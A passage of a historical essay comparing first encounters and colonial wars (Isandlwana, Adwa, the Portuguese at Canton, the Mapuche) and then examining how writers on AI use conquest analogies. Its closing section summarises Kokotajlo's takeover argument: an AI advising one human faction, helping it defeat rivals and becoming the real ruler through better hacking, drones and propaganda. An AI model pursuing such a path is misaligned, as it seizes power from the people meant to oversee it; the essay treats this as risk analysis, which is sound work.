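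*Was Lord Chelmsford Decoyed?*, an essay on the campaign, quotes several of Chelmsford's letters. In November 1878 he wrote that the Martini-Henry would surprise the Zulu so much that they would "not be formidable after the first effort". Around the start of the invasion he hoped to induce Cetshwayo to attack, which would save him "a great deal of trouble". On 16 January he told Frere that Cetshwayo would be "playing our game" if he ordered an attack. He expected the matter to be decided within a few more days, although his wagons were already sinking into swamps. He also believed that a Boer commando had covered the same route in six days in 1838, but the commando had crossed the river elsewhere.

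Shepstone expected the Zulu to turn against their king, but South African History Online notes that the invasion rallied them behind him.

### Isandlwana, 22 January 1879

The British Centre Column, which Chelmsford accompanied, crossed into Zululand at Rorke's Drift on 11 January and attacked Sihayo's stronghold the next day. On 20 January it camped below a rocky hill called Isandlwana. Chelmsford's own regulations called for entrenching a camp or forming the wagons into a laager around it, and Boers who had fought the Zulu had also advised him to form a laager. According to Thompson's *The Many Battles of Isandlwana*, Chelmsford said he did neither because he meant to stay only briefly, the ground was stony, and he needed the wagons to fetch supplies.

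On 21 January a reconnaissance party met a large group of Zulu in the hills to the south-east. At about two the next morning Chelmsford decided to pursue them with more than half of the column. He left about 1,200 men at the camp under Colonel Henry Pulleine and sent for Colonel Anthony Durnford, who was at Rorke's Drift with about 500 more men. Meanwhile, the main Zulu army of more than 20,000 had moved unseen into a valley about seven miles from the camp.

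Around midday British scouts rode up to the edge of the valley and found the Zulu army below. According to EBSCO, the Zulu had planned to attack the next day, but when the scouts opened fire the regiments ran forward at once. They attacked in their usual formation, with the centre in front while two wings, the "horns" of the bull, went round the enemy's flanks.

Pulleine had placed his infantry in a long line well in front of the tents, with the soldiers in some companies ten paces apart. Even so, their fire pinned down the Zulu centre, which showed that the Zulu had overestimated what a charge across open ground could do. But Durnford's horsemen on the British right ran short of ammunition and fell back, and the horns closed in behind the line. More than 1,300 of about 1,800 defenders died, including Pulleine and Durnford. At least 1,000 Zulu died, and some estimates are much higher.

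Chelmsford had received a note that morning that Zulu were advancing on the camp, but he did not turn back. He was about ten miles away and confident that Pulleine could hold out. *Was Lord Chelmsford Decoyed?* argues that the Zulu lured him away with false reports and a decoy force, but much of this is conjecture. Thompson's simpler explanation is that the British scouted badly, the Zulu hid their movements well, and Chelmsford underrated them.

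Chelmsford's staff blamed Durnford. Colonel Crealock, who had written the order summoning Durnford, claimed that it told him to take command of the camp, which would have made him responsible for its defence. Crealock's notebook, later found on the battlefield, showed that the order had only told Durnford to march there. Blaming a dead officer let the staff go on believing that the camp would have been safe if everyone had obeyed orders.

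Several thousand Zulu who had missed the main fighting crossed into Natal that afternoon and attacked the supply post at Rorke's Drift, where about 150 men had built barricades of biscuit boxes and sacks of maize. The defenders held out all night and lost 17 men, while more than 350 Zulu died. Cetshwayo's half-brother Dabulamanzi led the attack, which broke the king's instructions not to enter Natal and not to charge a fortified position. The British could hardly have guessed that the king had forbidden it.

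### Ulundi

Cetshwayo had the victory he wanted but could not use it. Zulu armies went home after a battle to purify themselves, report to the king and rest, so no force stayed in place to threaten Natal. He sent messengers asking for peace, but the British usually took them for spies or thought they were stalling.

Cetshwayo had understood that invading Natal would provoke Britain into seeking a complete victory, but he did not foresee that destroying a British column inside Zululand would do the same. The condition of the bodies added to British anger. Zulu warriors cut open the men they had killed because they believed this protected them from the dead, but the British took it for mutilation.

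About 10,000 reinforcements arrived. On 29 March a Zulu army attacked a fortified British camp at Khambula, again defying Cetshwayo's orders, and lost perhaps 2,000 men. Four days later more than 1,000 Zulu died attacking another defended position at Gingindlovu. Chelmsford began a second invasion at the end of May and this time fortified his camps carefully. When the king sent peace envoys, Chelmsford's demands included the surrender of an entire regiment's arms. He had learned that Sir Garnet Wolseley was on the way to replace him, so he had little interest in a settlement before he had won a battle. At the beginning of July Cetshwayo tried to send the British a herd of his white cattle as a peace offering, but one of his own regiments turned it back.

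On 4 July Chelmsford drew up about 5,200 men in a hollow square outside oNdini, with cannon and Gatling guns, an early kind of machine gun. Some 12,000 to 15,000 Zulu attacked but never reached the square. The battle lasted less than an hour. Chelmsford lost fewer than 20 men, and at least 470 Zulu died, perhaps as many as 1,500. The British burned the capital, and in August they captured Cetshwayo.

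The Cabinet then refused to annex Zululand. It had already reprimanded Frere and cut back his authority, and it soon abandoned confederation. Wolseley divided the kingdom among thirteen chiefs, who were soon fighting one another, and Britain annexed it in 1887.

### The treaty that Italy and Ethiopia each read differently

The quarrel between Italy and Ethiopia began with a sentence in a treaty. Italy had occupied the Red Sea port of Massawa in 1885 and was moving inland. In March 1889 the Ethiopian emperor, Yohannes IV, died after a battle with Sudanese forces. Menelik, the king of Shewa in the south, claimed the throne against a rival, Yohannes's son Mengesha. As TheCollector explains, Menelik wanted Italian support against Mengesha, and the Italians hoped to secure their position through an emperor who owed them something. On 2 May Menelik and the Italian envoy, Count Pietro Antonelli,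 signed the treaty at Wuchale.

The *Treaty of Wuchale* gave Italy a strip of the northern highlands that included Asmara. It also gave Menelik the exclusive right in Ethiopia to import weapons through Massawa. In the Italian version of Article 17, Menelik "consents to avail himself" of the Italian government for all his business with other powers. In the Amharic version, he can use Italy's help to communicate with them. Article 19 made both versions equally official on the grounds that they agreed "perfectly".

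In October 1889 Francesco Crispi, the Italian prime minister, notified the other European powers of Article 17, and Italy used it to claim a protectorate over Ethiopia. Menelik, unaware of this, wrote directly to several European rulers in December. By the summer of 1890 he had learned from the replies of Queen Victoria and the German emperor that they were treating Italy as his spokesman.

### Error or deceit?

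Some Italian writers blamed Menelik's interpreter, Yosef, for a bad translation, or said that Menelik had known what he was signing and later went back on it. In *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichalē Treaty* (1964), the historian Sven Rubenson argues that Antonelli was responsible. Antonelli knew some Amharic and had written the Italian draft himself. Italy had offered Menelik help with his foreign letters in 1883, and the Italian drafts of that year made this optional. In 1889 the Amharic wording stayed almost the same and only the Italian changed, so it is hard to see how Yosef could have caused the difference.

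Carlo Giglio (1965), in *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli*, blames Crispi. In his account, the Italian government wanted only to be Menelik's "postman" and had allowed Antonelli to soften the article or drop it. When Menelik refused to be bound, Antonelli agreed to make the clause optional. The Amharic text recorded this, but Antonelli left the Italian text unchanged because he thought spoken understandings mattered more than written ones. Crispi then used the Italian text against Antonelli's advice. Rubenson replied in *Professor Giglio, Antonelli and Article XVII of the Treaty of Wichalē* (1966) that Antonelli caused the trouble by signing two texts with different meanings, whatever he intended.

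Antonelli's own account of a later conversation is evidence against him. In February 1890, months after Crispi had notified the powers, Menelik asked him whether he had to use the Italian government out of friendship or because of an obligation, and Antonelli said out of friendship. Count Augusto Salimbeni, the Italian representative at Menelik's court, owed his position partly to Antonelli and at first tried to blame Yosef, but he had no answer to Yosef's explanation. Salimbeni wrote privately that such splendid success was achieved by writing in each text what its readers wanted and leaving those who came later to think about it.

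Antonelli may have been careless when he signed, but his answer to Menelik in 1890 was deceptive, and so was Crispi's policy once he knew what the Amharic said. In December 1890 Crispi told Antonelli that there could be no border agreement unless Menelik explicitly accepted that Italy represented him abroad. In January 1891, after a long council with his chiefs, Menelik offered to keep the Amharic wording or to drop the article altogether. The shogunate could accept the mismatch between the texts of the Kanagawa treaty because it left Japan with nothing worse than an unwanted consul. Menelik had more to lose by giving way, because Italy would have controlled his access to allies and weapons. So from 1891 each government knew what the other meant by Article 17, and they went to war over it more than four years later.

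### Menelik arms

Menelik wrote to the European rulers again in 1891, and in February 1893 he announced that he was ending the treaty. Meanwhile he bought weapons. Some had come from Italy or through Massawa, and French and Russian suppliers provided many more. The Italian journalist Vico Mantegazza later complained that Menelik had taken Italy's arms, money and support for his claim to the throne, and had then turned to whoever could still give him something. By 1895 Menelik had perhaps 100,000 rifles, many of them modern, and several dozen cannon.

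The Italians expected Menelik's rivals to help them, and for a while this was reasonable, since Mengesha had made his own agreement with them in 1891. But in 1894 Mengesha submitted to Menelik. In January 1895 General Oreste Baratieri's army of fewer than 4,000 men, nearly all of them Eritrean soldiers under Italian officers, defeated Mengesha's much larger force at Coatit, then occupied his province, Tigray. Baratieri returned to a hero's welcome in Rome, where he is said to have promised to bring Menelik back in a cage.

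Coatit misled the Italians much as Centane had misled Chelmsford. They had beaten one provincial lord and expected the emperor's army to be a somewhat larger version of his. According to most accounts of the war, they expected Menelik to raise 30,000 or 40,000 men. He raised between 73,000 and 100,000, from almost every part of the country. Ras Makonnen, the governor of Harar, had led an embassy to Italy in 1889, and some Italians hoped he would stay neutral. Instead he commanded Menelik's advance guard, which destroyed an Italian force of 2,350 at Amba Alagi in December 1895.

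In January 1896 Menelik besieged an Italian fort at Mekelle and cut off its water. When the garrison surrendered, he let its men march out with their weapons. He was still willing to make peace, and he gained time to move his army towards Adwa. But the talks that followed failed because the Italian government would not give up its claims under the treaty.

### Adwa, 1 March 1896

By late February Baratieri knew that he faced a very large army. He had only a few days' food left and wanted to retreat. But Crispi had telegraphed that the campaign looked like "military consumption" (tuberculosis) rather than a war, and Baratieri's brigade commanders urged him to attack. Baratieri did not know that Menelik's army had also eaten most of the local food and would soon have to leave. If he had known, he could have withdrawn a short distance and waited.

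He advanced on the night of 29 February with between 14,500 and 17,800 men. He hoped to occupy a line of hills before dawn and make the Ethiopians attack him there. His sketch map misnamed one of the hills, and General Albertone's brigade marched several kilometres beyond the others. At daybreak it ran into the main Ethiopian army, which overwhelmed it. The other brigades were too far apart to help one another, and the Ethiopians defeated them in turn. Baratieri lost more than half his army, with about 6,000 men killed and nearly 4,000 captured. Between 4,000 and 7,000 Ethiopians died.

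Crispi resigned within ten days, amid riots in Italian cities. In October 1896 Italy signed the Treaty of Addis Ababa, which cancelled the Treaty of Wuchale and recognised Ethiopia as fully independent. Italy kept its colony of Eritrea. Britain and France, which had colonies on Ethiopia's borders, made their own treaties with Menelik the next year.

### Why Britain came back and Italy did not

Menelik was much stronger than Cetshwayo. He lost only a small part of his army at Adwa, and nearly all his fighting men had firearms. The Zulu lost many of their best warriors at Isandlwana and could not replace them or hold an army together between battles. But this is only part of the explanation, because Italy could have continued the war. It had already sent large reinforcements, which in May relieved a fort at Adigrat, south of the Eritrean border.

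Politics in the two capitals mattered at least as much. The British Cabinet had not wanted the war, but the opposition would have attacked it for leaving Isandlwana unavenged, and Britain could afford a second campaign. In Italy the war was Crispi's policy, so his successor, Antonio di Rudinì, could blame him for it and make peace.

Menelik also had prisoners, whose families in Italy wanted them back. He released them as part of the peace, and Italy paid for their keep. The Zulu did not take prisoners, so after Isandlwana Cetshwayo had nothing that the British public wanted returned. He also could not appeal to other governments, as Menelik had been doing since 1889. His messages went to British officials in Natal, who passed them on to men who wanted to break his power.

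Britain did not always avenge its defeats. In December 1880 the Transvaal Boers rebelled, now that they no longer had to fear the Zulu army, and in February 1881 they beat a British force at Majuba Hill. William Gladstone, whose party had criticised the Zulu war in opposition, was now prime minister. His government made peace and restored the Boers' self-government under loose British supervision.

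### Would accurate information have prevented either war?

An accurate view of Ethiopia's strength would probably have prevented the war there. The Italian government was short of money, and Crispi wanted a cheap success. If he had believed in 1894 that Menelik could bring almost 100,000 men to Tigray, with modern rifles and the support of his rivals, he would have had good reason to stay in Eritrea. The peace of 1896 was also close to what Menelik had offered in 1891, when he was ready to keep or drop Article 17 on his own terms and leave Italy its colony. Italy could have negotiated that settlement before the war, in which it lost thousands of men.

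There was still some risk of a commitment problem, because Menelik was growing stronger every year and the Italians might fear that he would later use his rifles to take back the highlands. That may have made Crispi more impatient. But Menelik did not invade Eritrea even after Adwa, when its defenders were at their weakest. The settlement lasted until 1935, when Italy under Mussolini invaded again with aircraft and poison gas.

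The Zulu case is harder, because better information would not have prevented the war. If Frere had known how well the Zulu could fight, he would most likely have asked for more troops, and Chelmsford would have formed a laager. Bulwer told Frere that Cetshwayo was peaceful, and Frere went ahead anyway. He objected to any independent army next to Natal and the Transvaal, whatever its king planned to do with it.

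Cetshwayo offered cattle but could not give up his army, because without it he would have had no way to hold Britain to any promise. Finland faced the same commitment problem over its islands, but Cetshwayo had much more at stake. He would have had little reason to trust even a sincere British guarantee after Shepstone had changed sides over the boundary.

More information might have made a difference in London. Hicks Beach, Carnarvon's successor as colonial secretary, opposed a war and could have forbidden the ultimatum if he had read it before Frere's representatives delivered it. News of Isandlwana took twenty days to reach him. A telegraph cable reached Durban, Natal's main port, in December 1879, five months after Ulundi.

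## What the encounters have in common and where they differ

A telegraph cable might have let the British Cabinet stop Frere, but no message from Spain was likely to turn Pizarro back. The table compares the seven main encounters. The column on dealings shows how long or how much the two sides had been in contact before the most decisive clash.

| Encounter | What each side knew beforehand | Who misread intentions | Who misread capabilities | Interpreters | Local allies | Dealings before the decisive clash | Outcome |
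|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Bay, 1642 | Almost nothing | The Dutch, perhaps Māori too | Nobody, as far as we can tell | None | None | An evening and a morning | Four Dutch dead; Tasman leaves |
| Kealakekua Bay, 1779 | Cook knew the Pacific; Hawaiians had met him once, on Kauai | Both sides | Cook | Officers with some Tahitian | None who fought | Four weeks, with a break | Cook, four marines and about seventeen Hawaiians dead; then peace |
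| Mexico, 1519–21 | Cortés knew the Caribbean; the Mexica had seen ships since 1517 | Moctezuma | Tlaxcala, at first | Malintzin, at first with a second interpreter | Tlaxcala and many others, for Spain | Thirteen months | Spanish conquest |
| Peru, 1532–36 | Pizarro knew about Mexico; Atahualpa had reports from the coast | Atahualpa | Atahualpa | Men from the Peruvian coast | Huascar's party and others, for Spain | Weeks of messages and one visit | Spanish conquest |
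| Japan, 1853–64 | Japan knew of China's defeat; Perry had studied earlier visits | The shogunate, about Perry's readiness to fight; Western diplomats, about who could sign treaties | Many samurai in Satsuma and Chōshū | Dutch speakers, with Chinese for documents | None | Ten years | Treaty in 1854; limited battles in 1863–64 |
| Zululand, 1879 | Neighbours since the 1840s | Frere, or so he claimed | Chelmsford and many younger Zulu | Easy to find | African troops from Natal, for Britain | More than thirty years | Zulu victory, then British conquest |
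| Ethiopia, 1889–96 | Several years of dealings | Menelik, until 1890 | Italy | Yosef, and Antonelli's own Amharic | Eritrean soldiers, for Italy | Seven years | Ethiopian victory, then peace |

The British and the Zulu went to war despite long acquaintance, while Perry got his treaty with Japan after two short visits. Interpreters did not make violence less likely either. Few people died at Golden Bay, where there was no interpreter, and many died in Mexico, where Cortés had an excellent one. But this does not show that talking is useless, since those who meant to stay and rule tried hardest to find interpreters.

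### Expeditions that few people remember

All seven encounters are famous, mostly because something dramatic happened, and that makes them a poor sample. Suppose that, of 100 expeditions to unfamiliar countries, 10 end in conquest, and that popular histories cover 9 of the conquests but only 3 of the other 90 expeditions. Someone who read about all 12 would see conquest in three quarters of them, although only a tenth of all the expeditions ended that way. They might then credit the conquests to boldness or steel weapons, without learning that most of the failed expeditions had those too. The same objection applies to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, in which Daniel Kokotajlo draws lessons for AI from three successful conquerors.

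Dyck describes two failures that most histories mention only in passing. Pedro de Alvarado, whose men had killed the dancers in Tenochtitlan, sailed from Guatemala in 1534 to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of the Indigenous people he forced to come with him died in the snow of the Andes, and he found that another Spaniard had already claimed Quito. The Welsers, a German banking family, governed Venezuela from 1528 to 1556. Germans largely forgot the colony until the nineteenth century, when writers used it to justify taking colonies in Africa.

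The Portuguese in China are a better test, because they had recently conquered Malacca, a rich trading city on the Malay Peninsula. Zhang (2005), in *On the Portuguese Trade in China, 1513-1520*, shows that they began well. In 1513 Jorge Álvares anchored at an island in the mouth of the Pearl River, and officials let him trade from his ship but not go on to Canton, now Guangzhou. Each foreign nation had its own anchorage. Customs men came out to value the cargo and took 20 per cent of the pepper and 10 per cent of most other goods. Álvares sailed away with a full hold. He left behind a stone carved with the Portuguese coat of arms, which the Chinese could not have understood, just as the Tasmanians could not have understood Tasman's flag.

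In 1517 a Portuguese fleet brought an ambassador who said he came from the country of the "Feringis" to pay tribute. Officials checked the compendium of Ming law, found no such country among the tributaries, and wrote to Beijing for instructions. The governor made the visitors practise court ceremony in a temple for three days before he would see them. According to The China Project's *Battle of Tunmen*, three years of negotiations, bribes and rumours followed.

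Meanwhile another captain, Simão de Andrade, arrived in 1519. He stopped other foreign ships from selling until he had sold his own cargo, and he refused to pay duty. One official complained that the Portuguese had hit him and knocked off his cap, and another that they were building fortresses. The Portuguese may have seen the buildings as protection for their goods against pirates, since an earlier captain had received permission to build a stone house for that purpose. A separate article, also called *Battle of Tunmen*, adds that Simão bought and kidnapped children to sell as slaves, and that people along the coast believed the Portuguese were eating them.

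In 1521 officials at Canton told the Portuguese to leave, but the Portuguese refused. Ming forces drove them out that year and defeated them again in 1522. Gunn (2024) reports the historian Tonio Andrade's finding that the Portuguese had much better guns in the first year, but that Chinese artillery seriously damaged their ships in the second. The Ming later copied Portuguese guns, which they called *folangi*, or Frankish guns, and adapted them to their own needs.

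Spain had a much longer failure in southern Chile. The Mapuche, as Disi Pavlic describes them in *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited*, had no king or capital to capture. At first they fought the Spaniards in huge open battles that were partly religious rituals and gave warriors a chance to show their courage in single combat. The Mapuche lost three thousand men in one such battle at Andalién. The Spaniards did not follow the rules the Mapuche expected of an enemy. They had come to seize chiefs and workers, and within a few months they had put about twenty thousand people to work in gold mines.

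Later generations of Mapuche fought differently. They learned to ride, built forts and attacked in small squadrons that relieved one another. They moved their fields to remote valleys and planted wheat, which they could harvest sooner than maize, so the Spaniards had less chance to destroy it. In December 1598 about 150 warriors were looking for supply convoys to rob when they found the Spanish governor asleep in camp at Curalaba, with no sentry on duty. They killed him, and in the uprising that followed Spain lost more than half its settlements in Chile.

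Spain then fortified the Bío-Bío River and paid for a permanent army to guard it, the only one in its American empire. The Mapuche kept their independence until Chile and Argentina conquered them in 1883. Historians disagree about how much of this period was spent at war. Villalobos thinks relations were mostly peaceful after 1655, while Boccara thinks the Spaniards kept trying to dominate the Mapuche by converting them. By one estimate, epidemics killed as many as four fifths of the Mapuche, yet they stayed independent, so disease alone cannot explain why the Mexica and Incas fell.

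### Taking strangers for a familiar type

Wendt writes that people who face a situation with no precedent must work out its meaning by analogy or invent a meaning. Nearly everyone in these encounters used analogy. The Dutch took the men in the canoes for shy traders, Moctezuma dealt with Cortés as he would have dealt with a neighbouring ruler, Chelmsford expected the Zulu to fight like the Xhosa, and the Mapuche took the Spaniards for the usual sort of enemy. These analogies often fitted the first few meetings and then failed, because the strangers wanted something that familiar visitors or enemies did not.

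The Ming officials did better because they had a written list. The Feringis were not on it, so the officials could tell that they did not know who these people were. Their routine for such a case was to teach the visitors the ceremonies, let them trade under the existing rules, and ask Beijing.

People who already had experience of strangers usually had an advantage, but their own past successes could mislead them. Cook had taken chiefs hostage without provoking a battle, Chelmsford had won a war against the Xhosa, and Baratieri had beaten a provincial lord. Each then used the same approach on people who reacted differently. Lessons from other people's failures were more reliable. Perry avoided Biddle's mistakes, and the shogunate changed its orders after hearing how badly the war was going for China. Pizarro is the main exception. He copied Cortés's successful method and it worked again,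 perhaps because he carried it out by ambush, against an unarmed crowd.

A power can also learn from others' encounters only if someone brings it the news. The Dutch told Japan about China, though for their own reasons. Envoys from the exiled king of Malacca brought complaints about the Portuguese to Beijing, and officials urged the emperor to reject the Portuguese embassy. Atahualpa had no one to tell him what had happened in Mexico.

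### Hostages and treaties

Cook, Cortés and Pizarro all tried to control a people by holding its ruler, and only Pizarro succeeded for long. Moctezuma's subjects replaced him, and Kalaniʻōpuʻu's subjects never let Cook get him into a boat. Captors who use this method assume that people will go on obeying a captive ruler. This is a guess about how another society works, usually based on the captors' own kings or on rulers they have met elsewhere.

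The method also depends on the society having a single ruler. Some historians say the Mapuche resisted for so long because they had none, whereas a conqueror can take over a hierarchical society by removing its rulers or winning them over. Disi Pavlic finds this explanation incomplete, because most societies without kings fell to the Spaniards too. The Mapuche twice killed the highest Spanish official in Chile, but Spain appointed a replacement each time and the war continued.

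In four cases the two sides came away from the same words or gestures with different ideas of what they had agreed: the Treaty of Wuchale, the Treaty of Kanagawa, Moctezuma's speech of welcome and the beer that Atahualpa served. The misunderstanding mattered more when somebody had a use for it. Crispi and Cortés each used the reading that suited them to claim authority over a country. The shogunate, which had misunderstood less than it claimed, only wanted Harris to leave. Clear language did not guarantee peace, though. The Zulu understood Frere's ultimatum, and it led to war because Cetshwayo could not accept it.

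### What people learned by fighting

Most of those who underestimated an opponent discovered their mistake by fighting. Tlaxcala learned quickly enough to change sides, and Satsuma learned with losses it could bear. The Ming and the Portuguese revised their views of each other's guns within a year. In terms of Fearon's model, these battles brought the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning closer together, which made it easier to find terms that both preferred to more fighting.

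But people also drew false conclusions about one opponent from fighting another, as the Italians did when they judged Menelik's strength by Mengesha's. The losing side could use what it learned only if it still had an army and some time. The Mapuche had decades, but Atahualpa learned what cavalry could do during the half-hour attack in which he was captured. The British learned at Isandlwana how dangerous the Zulu were, but they sent more troops instead of offering better terms.

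### Who else gained

Several outsiders gained from an encounter between two others. The Transvaal Boers rebelled against Britain once the Zulu army no longer threatened them, and regained self-government. The Dutch, Russians, British and French made treaties with Japan after Perry had taken the risk of the first one.

People who used the newcomers against a neighbour generally kept less of their independence. Tlaxcala won privileges but lost its independence, and Manco ended up besieging the men he had welcomed. The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala helped Alvarado fight their neighbours, the K'iche, and then rose against him. Dyck notes that newly studied town records show one of their kings, Cahí Ymox, leading a second uprising between 1533 and 1535. The Boers and the European powers dealt with people who had no plans to rule them, or who could not hold them cheaply, whereas the Kaqchikel had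 let a conqueror into their own country.

These alliances were not always foolish. According to the historian Stefan Rinke, some Nahuatl-speaking peoples briefly lived better after the Mexica fell. The allies had good reason to fear the neighbour they knew. But any that refused the newcomers risked letting a rival ally with them instead.

### If both sides had known the truth

Suppose that in each encounter both sides had known what the other wanted, how strong it was and what it was about to do, but had been no kinder or more trustworthy. Would people still have killed one another?

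The killings at Golden Bay probably would not have happened if each side had understood the other. The Dutch wanted water and fresh food, and Māori could have shown them a stream away from the gardens or told them to leave. At Kealakekua Bay, Cook would have known that Kalaniʻōpuʻu had no part in the theft of the cutter and that taking him hostage would mean a battle. The cutter was not worth a battle, and neither side wanted anything else badly enough to fight for it. There might still have been scuffles over stolen tools.

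Crispi would probably not have gone to war with Ethiopia in 1895 either, since he wanted control of the country only if it came cheaply. Perry and the shogunate avoided fighting even without full information, and having it would mainly have weakened Perry's threats. It is harder to say what would have happened in 1863 and 1864. Satsuma's gunners might have held their fire if they had known that the British seized the steamers only to speed up the talks. Chōshū's leaders would probably still have kept the strait closed, since an accurate warning from Itō and Inoue did not change their minds.

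Full information could have changed the timing of the wars in Mexico, Peru and Zululand, but it would not have removed their causes. If Atahualpa had understood what Pizarro's horsemen could do, he would have defended the passes or refused to come to the square. If Pizarro had known that Atahualpa understood this, he would have had good reason to turn back, because his 168 men were strong enough only against someone who misjudged them. He or another captain would have returned with more ships. So full information might have prevented the massacre at Cajamarca, but not a war for Peru.

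Frere would have wanted the war in Zululand in any case. If the Cabinet had learned of the ultimatum in time and overruled him, the Zulu would probably have kept their kingdom for some years. But the Transvaal dispute would have remained, and so would British officials' fear of an independent army on the border.

The violence at Golden Bay, Kealakekua Bay and Kagoshima and in Ethiopia therefore came mainly from misreading. In the other three wars, one side wanted something that the other could not hand over without losing the power to enforce any bargain. The division is not sharp, because Italy also set out to dominate another country. The two groups differed partly in how much each invader was prepared to lose. Crispi's government fell after one major defeat, while Cortés would have lost most of what he had if he had gone home without a conquest.

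### Weapons, allies and deference

Scholars who compare European conquests have argued mostly about why Europeans won. One common answer, the "military revolution" thesis, is that constant wars at home pushed European states to develop better guns, tactics and governments, and that these let them conquer other continents. In a review, Hare describes *Empires of the Weak*, by the political scientist Jason Sharman, as an attempt to dismantle that explanation.

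In *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman argues that European expeditions overseas lacked the features that defined the military revolution in Europe. Blocks of musketeers protected by pikemen hardly ever fought outside Europe, and the expeditions were tiny. Before the Industrial Revolution, he says, Europeans expanded by winning local support and especially by deferring to powerful rulers.

The Dutch, who lived on the tiny island of Deshima and wrote news reports for the shogunate, fit Sharman's argument very well. So do the Portuguese in China, as long as they paid their duties. When Simão de Andrade stopped deferring, his countrymen lost the trade. Mexico and Peru support the point about allies. Steel swords and cavalry also mattered there, but they were much older than the military revolution, so Sharman can accept their importance without giving up his argument.

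His argument seems weakest on sea power and money. The Mexica and the Incas could defeat Spaniards on land but could not stop ships from bringing more of them. In the 1790s Britain's East India Company controlled the sea and had more revenue than any rival in India, and both advantages helped it conquer the state of Mysore. Ming China was different because it had a fleet and guns of its own.

Sharman also holds that non-Europeans did better when they fought in a different style than when they copied European armies. The cases of the Mapuche and Quizo Yupanqui support this. But Japan and Ethiopia bought modern weapons and kept their independence, and the Ming copied Portuguese guns after defeating the Portuguese. The Zulu had bought guns too, but they kept their old tactics and lost. Whether people copied Europeans seems to have mattered less than whether they changed their whole way of fighting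 to suit the enemy and the weapons they had.

*Networks of Domination*, by the political scientist Paul MacDonald, deals with the nineteenth century, when European industry gave conquerors a much clearer advantage. MacDonald argues that military strength was still not enough, and that conquerors did best where they already had ties to local elites, could recruit collaborators and could exploit divisions among the people they attacked.

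Ethiopia is a good example. The Italians had counted on Mengesha and Makonnen, and they lost when both men fought for Menelik. Zululand is a weaker example. Shepstone expected the Zulu to desert their king. Most did not, but Britain still won by sending 10,000 more men. Local ties may have mattered more after the British victory, because Wolseley's attempt to control the country through thirteen chiefs led to a civil war.

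### Counting first contacts

Sharman and MacDonald compare conquests, which are only some of the possible results of a first encounter. Wendt had a broader comparison in mind when he wrote that a systematic study of first contacts would be interesting. Such a study would need a list of encounters not chosen by outcome, such as every first landing recorded in a set of ships' logs. It would also need to record what each side knew and did before anyone could tell how the meeting would end.

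That would bring in the many landings at which people traded some fish for nails and parted. But the logs give only the visitors' side, and a captain who wrote pages about a fight might spend one line on a quiet afternoon. Peoples who destroyed a ship and its crew may not appear at all.

The encounters also influenced one another. Pizarro knew what Cortés had done, the shogunate was reacting to a war in China, and Tasman's report may have helped keep other Europeans away from New Zealand for more than a century. Counting each meeting as a separate trial would therefore overstate how much evidence there is.

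## How writers on AI have used the conquests

Nobody has compiled a full list of first encounters, so people usually reason by analogy from one or two. Writers on AI have mostly used the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Their conclusions are reliable only to the extent that the factors that decided those wars would also decide a conflict with AI.

### Which features have to match

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied why American officials sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965. He treats a historical analogy as an inference that if two events share one feature, and the earlier event also had a second, the later one probably will too. The officials relied most on the comparison with Korea, where the United States had saved a friendly government from a communist attack. George Ball, a senior State Department official, objected that in Korea the United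 States had a United Nations mandate and was defending a stable government against an army that had openly crossed a border. Most of his colleagues kept the comparison anyway.

An analogy supports a prediction only if the shared features helped cause the outcome and the new case has everything else the outcome depended on. Korea and Vietnam were both divided Asian countries with a communist north, but South Korea survived for other reasons. Chelmsford's reasoning from the Xhosa to the Zulu fails the second condition. He was right that both would charge British rifles, but he had beaten the Xhosa from a prepared position, and his troops had none at Isandlwana.

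### Columbus and the aliens

People who search for extraterrestrial intelligence have argued about such comparisons for decades. NASA began its first search on 12 October 1992, exactly 500 years after Columbus landed in the Americas. Charbonneau's *Imaginative Cosmos* shows that astronomers embraced the parallel but were uneasy about its implications. In 2010 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that a visit from aliens might go as badly for us as Columbus's landing did for Native Americans.

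The anthropologist Kathryn Denning thinks comparisons of this kind are probably useless. In her chapter of Vakoch's *Astrobiology, History, and Society* (2013), she suggests asking of any analogy how well we know the original case, whether it is similar enough to the new one, and whether it will fix our picture of the new case before we have studied it. She also asks whether the comparison could harm the people in the original case. For instance, when archaeologists use present-day African hunters to explain a 30,000-year-old European site, they make living people sound like relics of the Stone Age, and governments have used that idea to justify resettling such people by force.

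Denning complains that popular histories of the conquests are too simple to argue from, and that people choose the episodes that suit them. Michael Michaud, a writer on alien contact whom she cites, noticed that optimists and pessimists about contact favour different cases. She also objected, according to the Canadian magazine The Walrus, that the Columbus story makes the destruction sound more complete than it was. Many Indigenous nations survived, and in places two societies slowly merged through friendship and intermarriage.

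Her own account of the conquests is also too simple. She writes that the Old World triumphed "categorically" because epidemics destroyed the population of the New. This explains the century after the conquests well, when disease did enormous damage, but it explains the fall of Tenochtitlan less well, because the besieging army was overwhelmingly Indigenous and smallpox had struck both sides.

Some of the criticism depends on the circumstances of alien contact. The most likely form of contact is a radio signal from many light years away, with no landing, no soldiers and no germs, so NASA's *Archaeology, anthropology and interstellar communication* records a recommendation to study how ideas pass between cultures rather than physical encounters. That objection does not apply to AI, which already runs on our own computers and can act through them. Researchers can also use existing AI systems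 to test ideas suggested by a historical case, which they cannot do with aliens. But Denning's question about how well we know the historical case applies to both alien contact and AI.

### Kokotajlo's three conquerors

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* in February 2020 for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He argued against the view that an AI could take over the world only if it first became more powerful than everyone else combined. He admitted he was no historian and had read little beyond Wikipedia.

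His third and least known conqueror is Afonso de Albuquerque. Portuguese ships had first reached the Indian Ocean in 1498. In 1506 Afonso helped the Portuguese king plan to seize the ports that controlled the ocean's trade and end free trade there. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. His enemies were much richer, and in several battles they had more cannon. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510, and Malacca in 1511.

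Kokotajlo argues that all three men won despite four handicaps, and he finds a lesson about AI in each.

The conquistadors had a tiny share of the world's resources. Cortés landed with perhaps one soldier for every thousand in Tenochtitlan, and he won largely through diplomacy. An AI might likewise begin as an adviser to one group of humans, help that group defeat the others, and end up as the real ruler.

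The second was that their technology and skill were better than their opponents', but not hugely so. Steel armour did not make a man invulnerable, and gunpowder was scarce. So better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, intelligence analysis and propaganda might be enough for an AI, without swarms of tiny self-copying robots.

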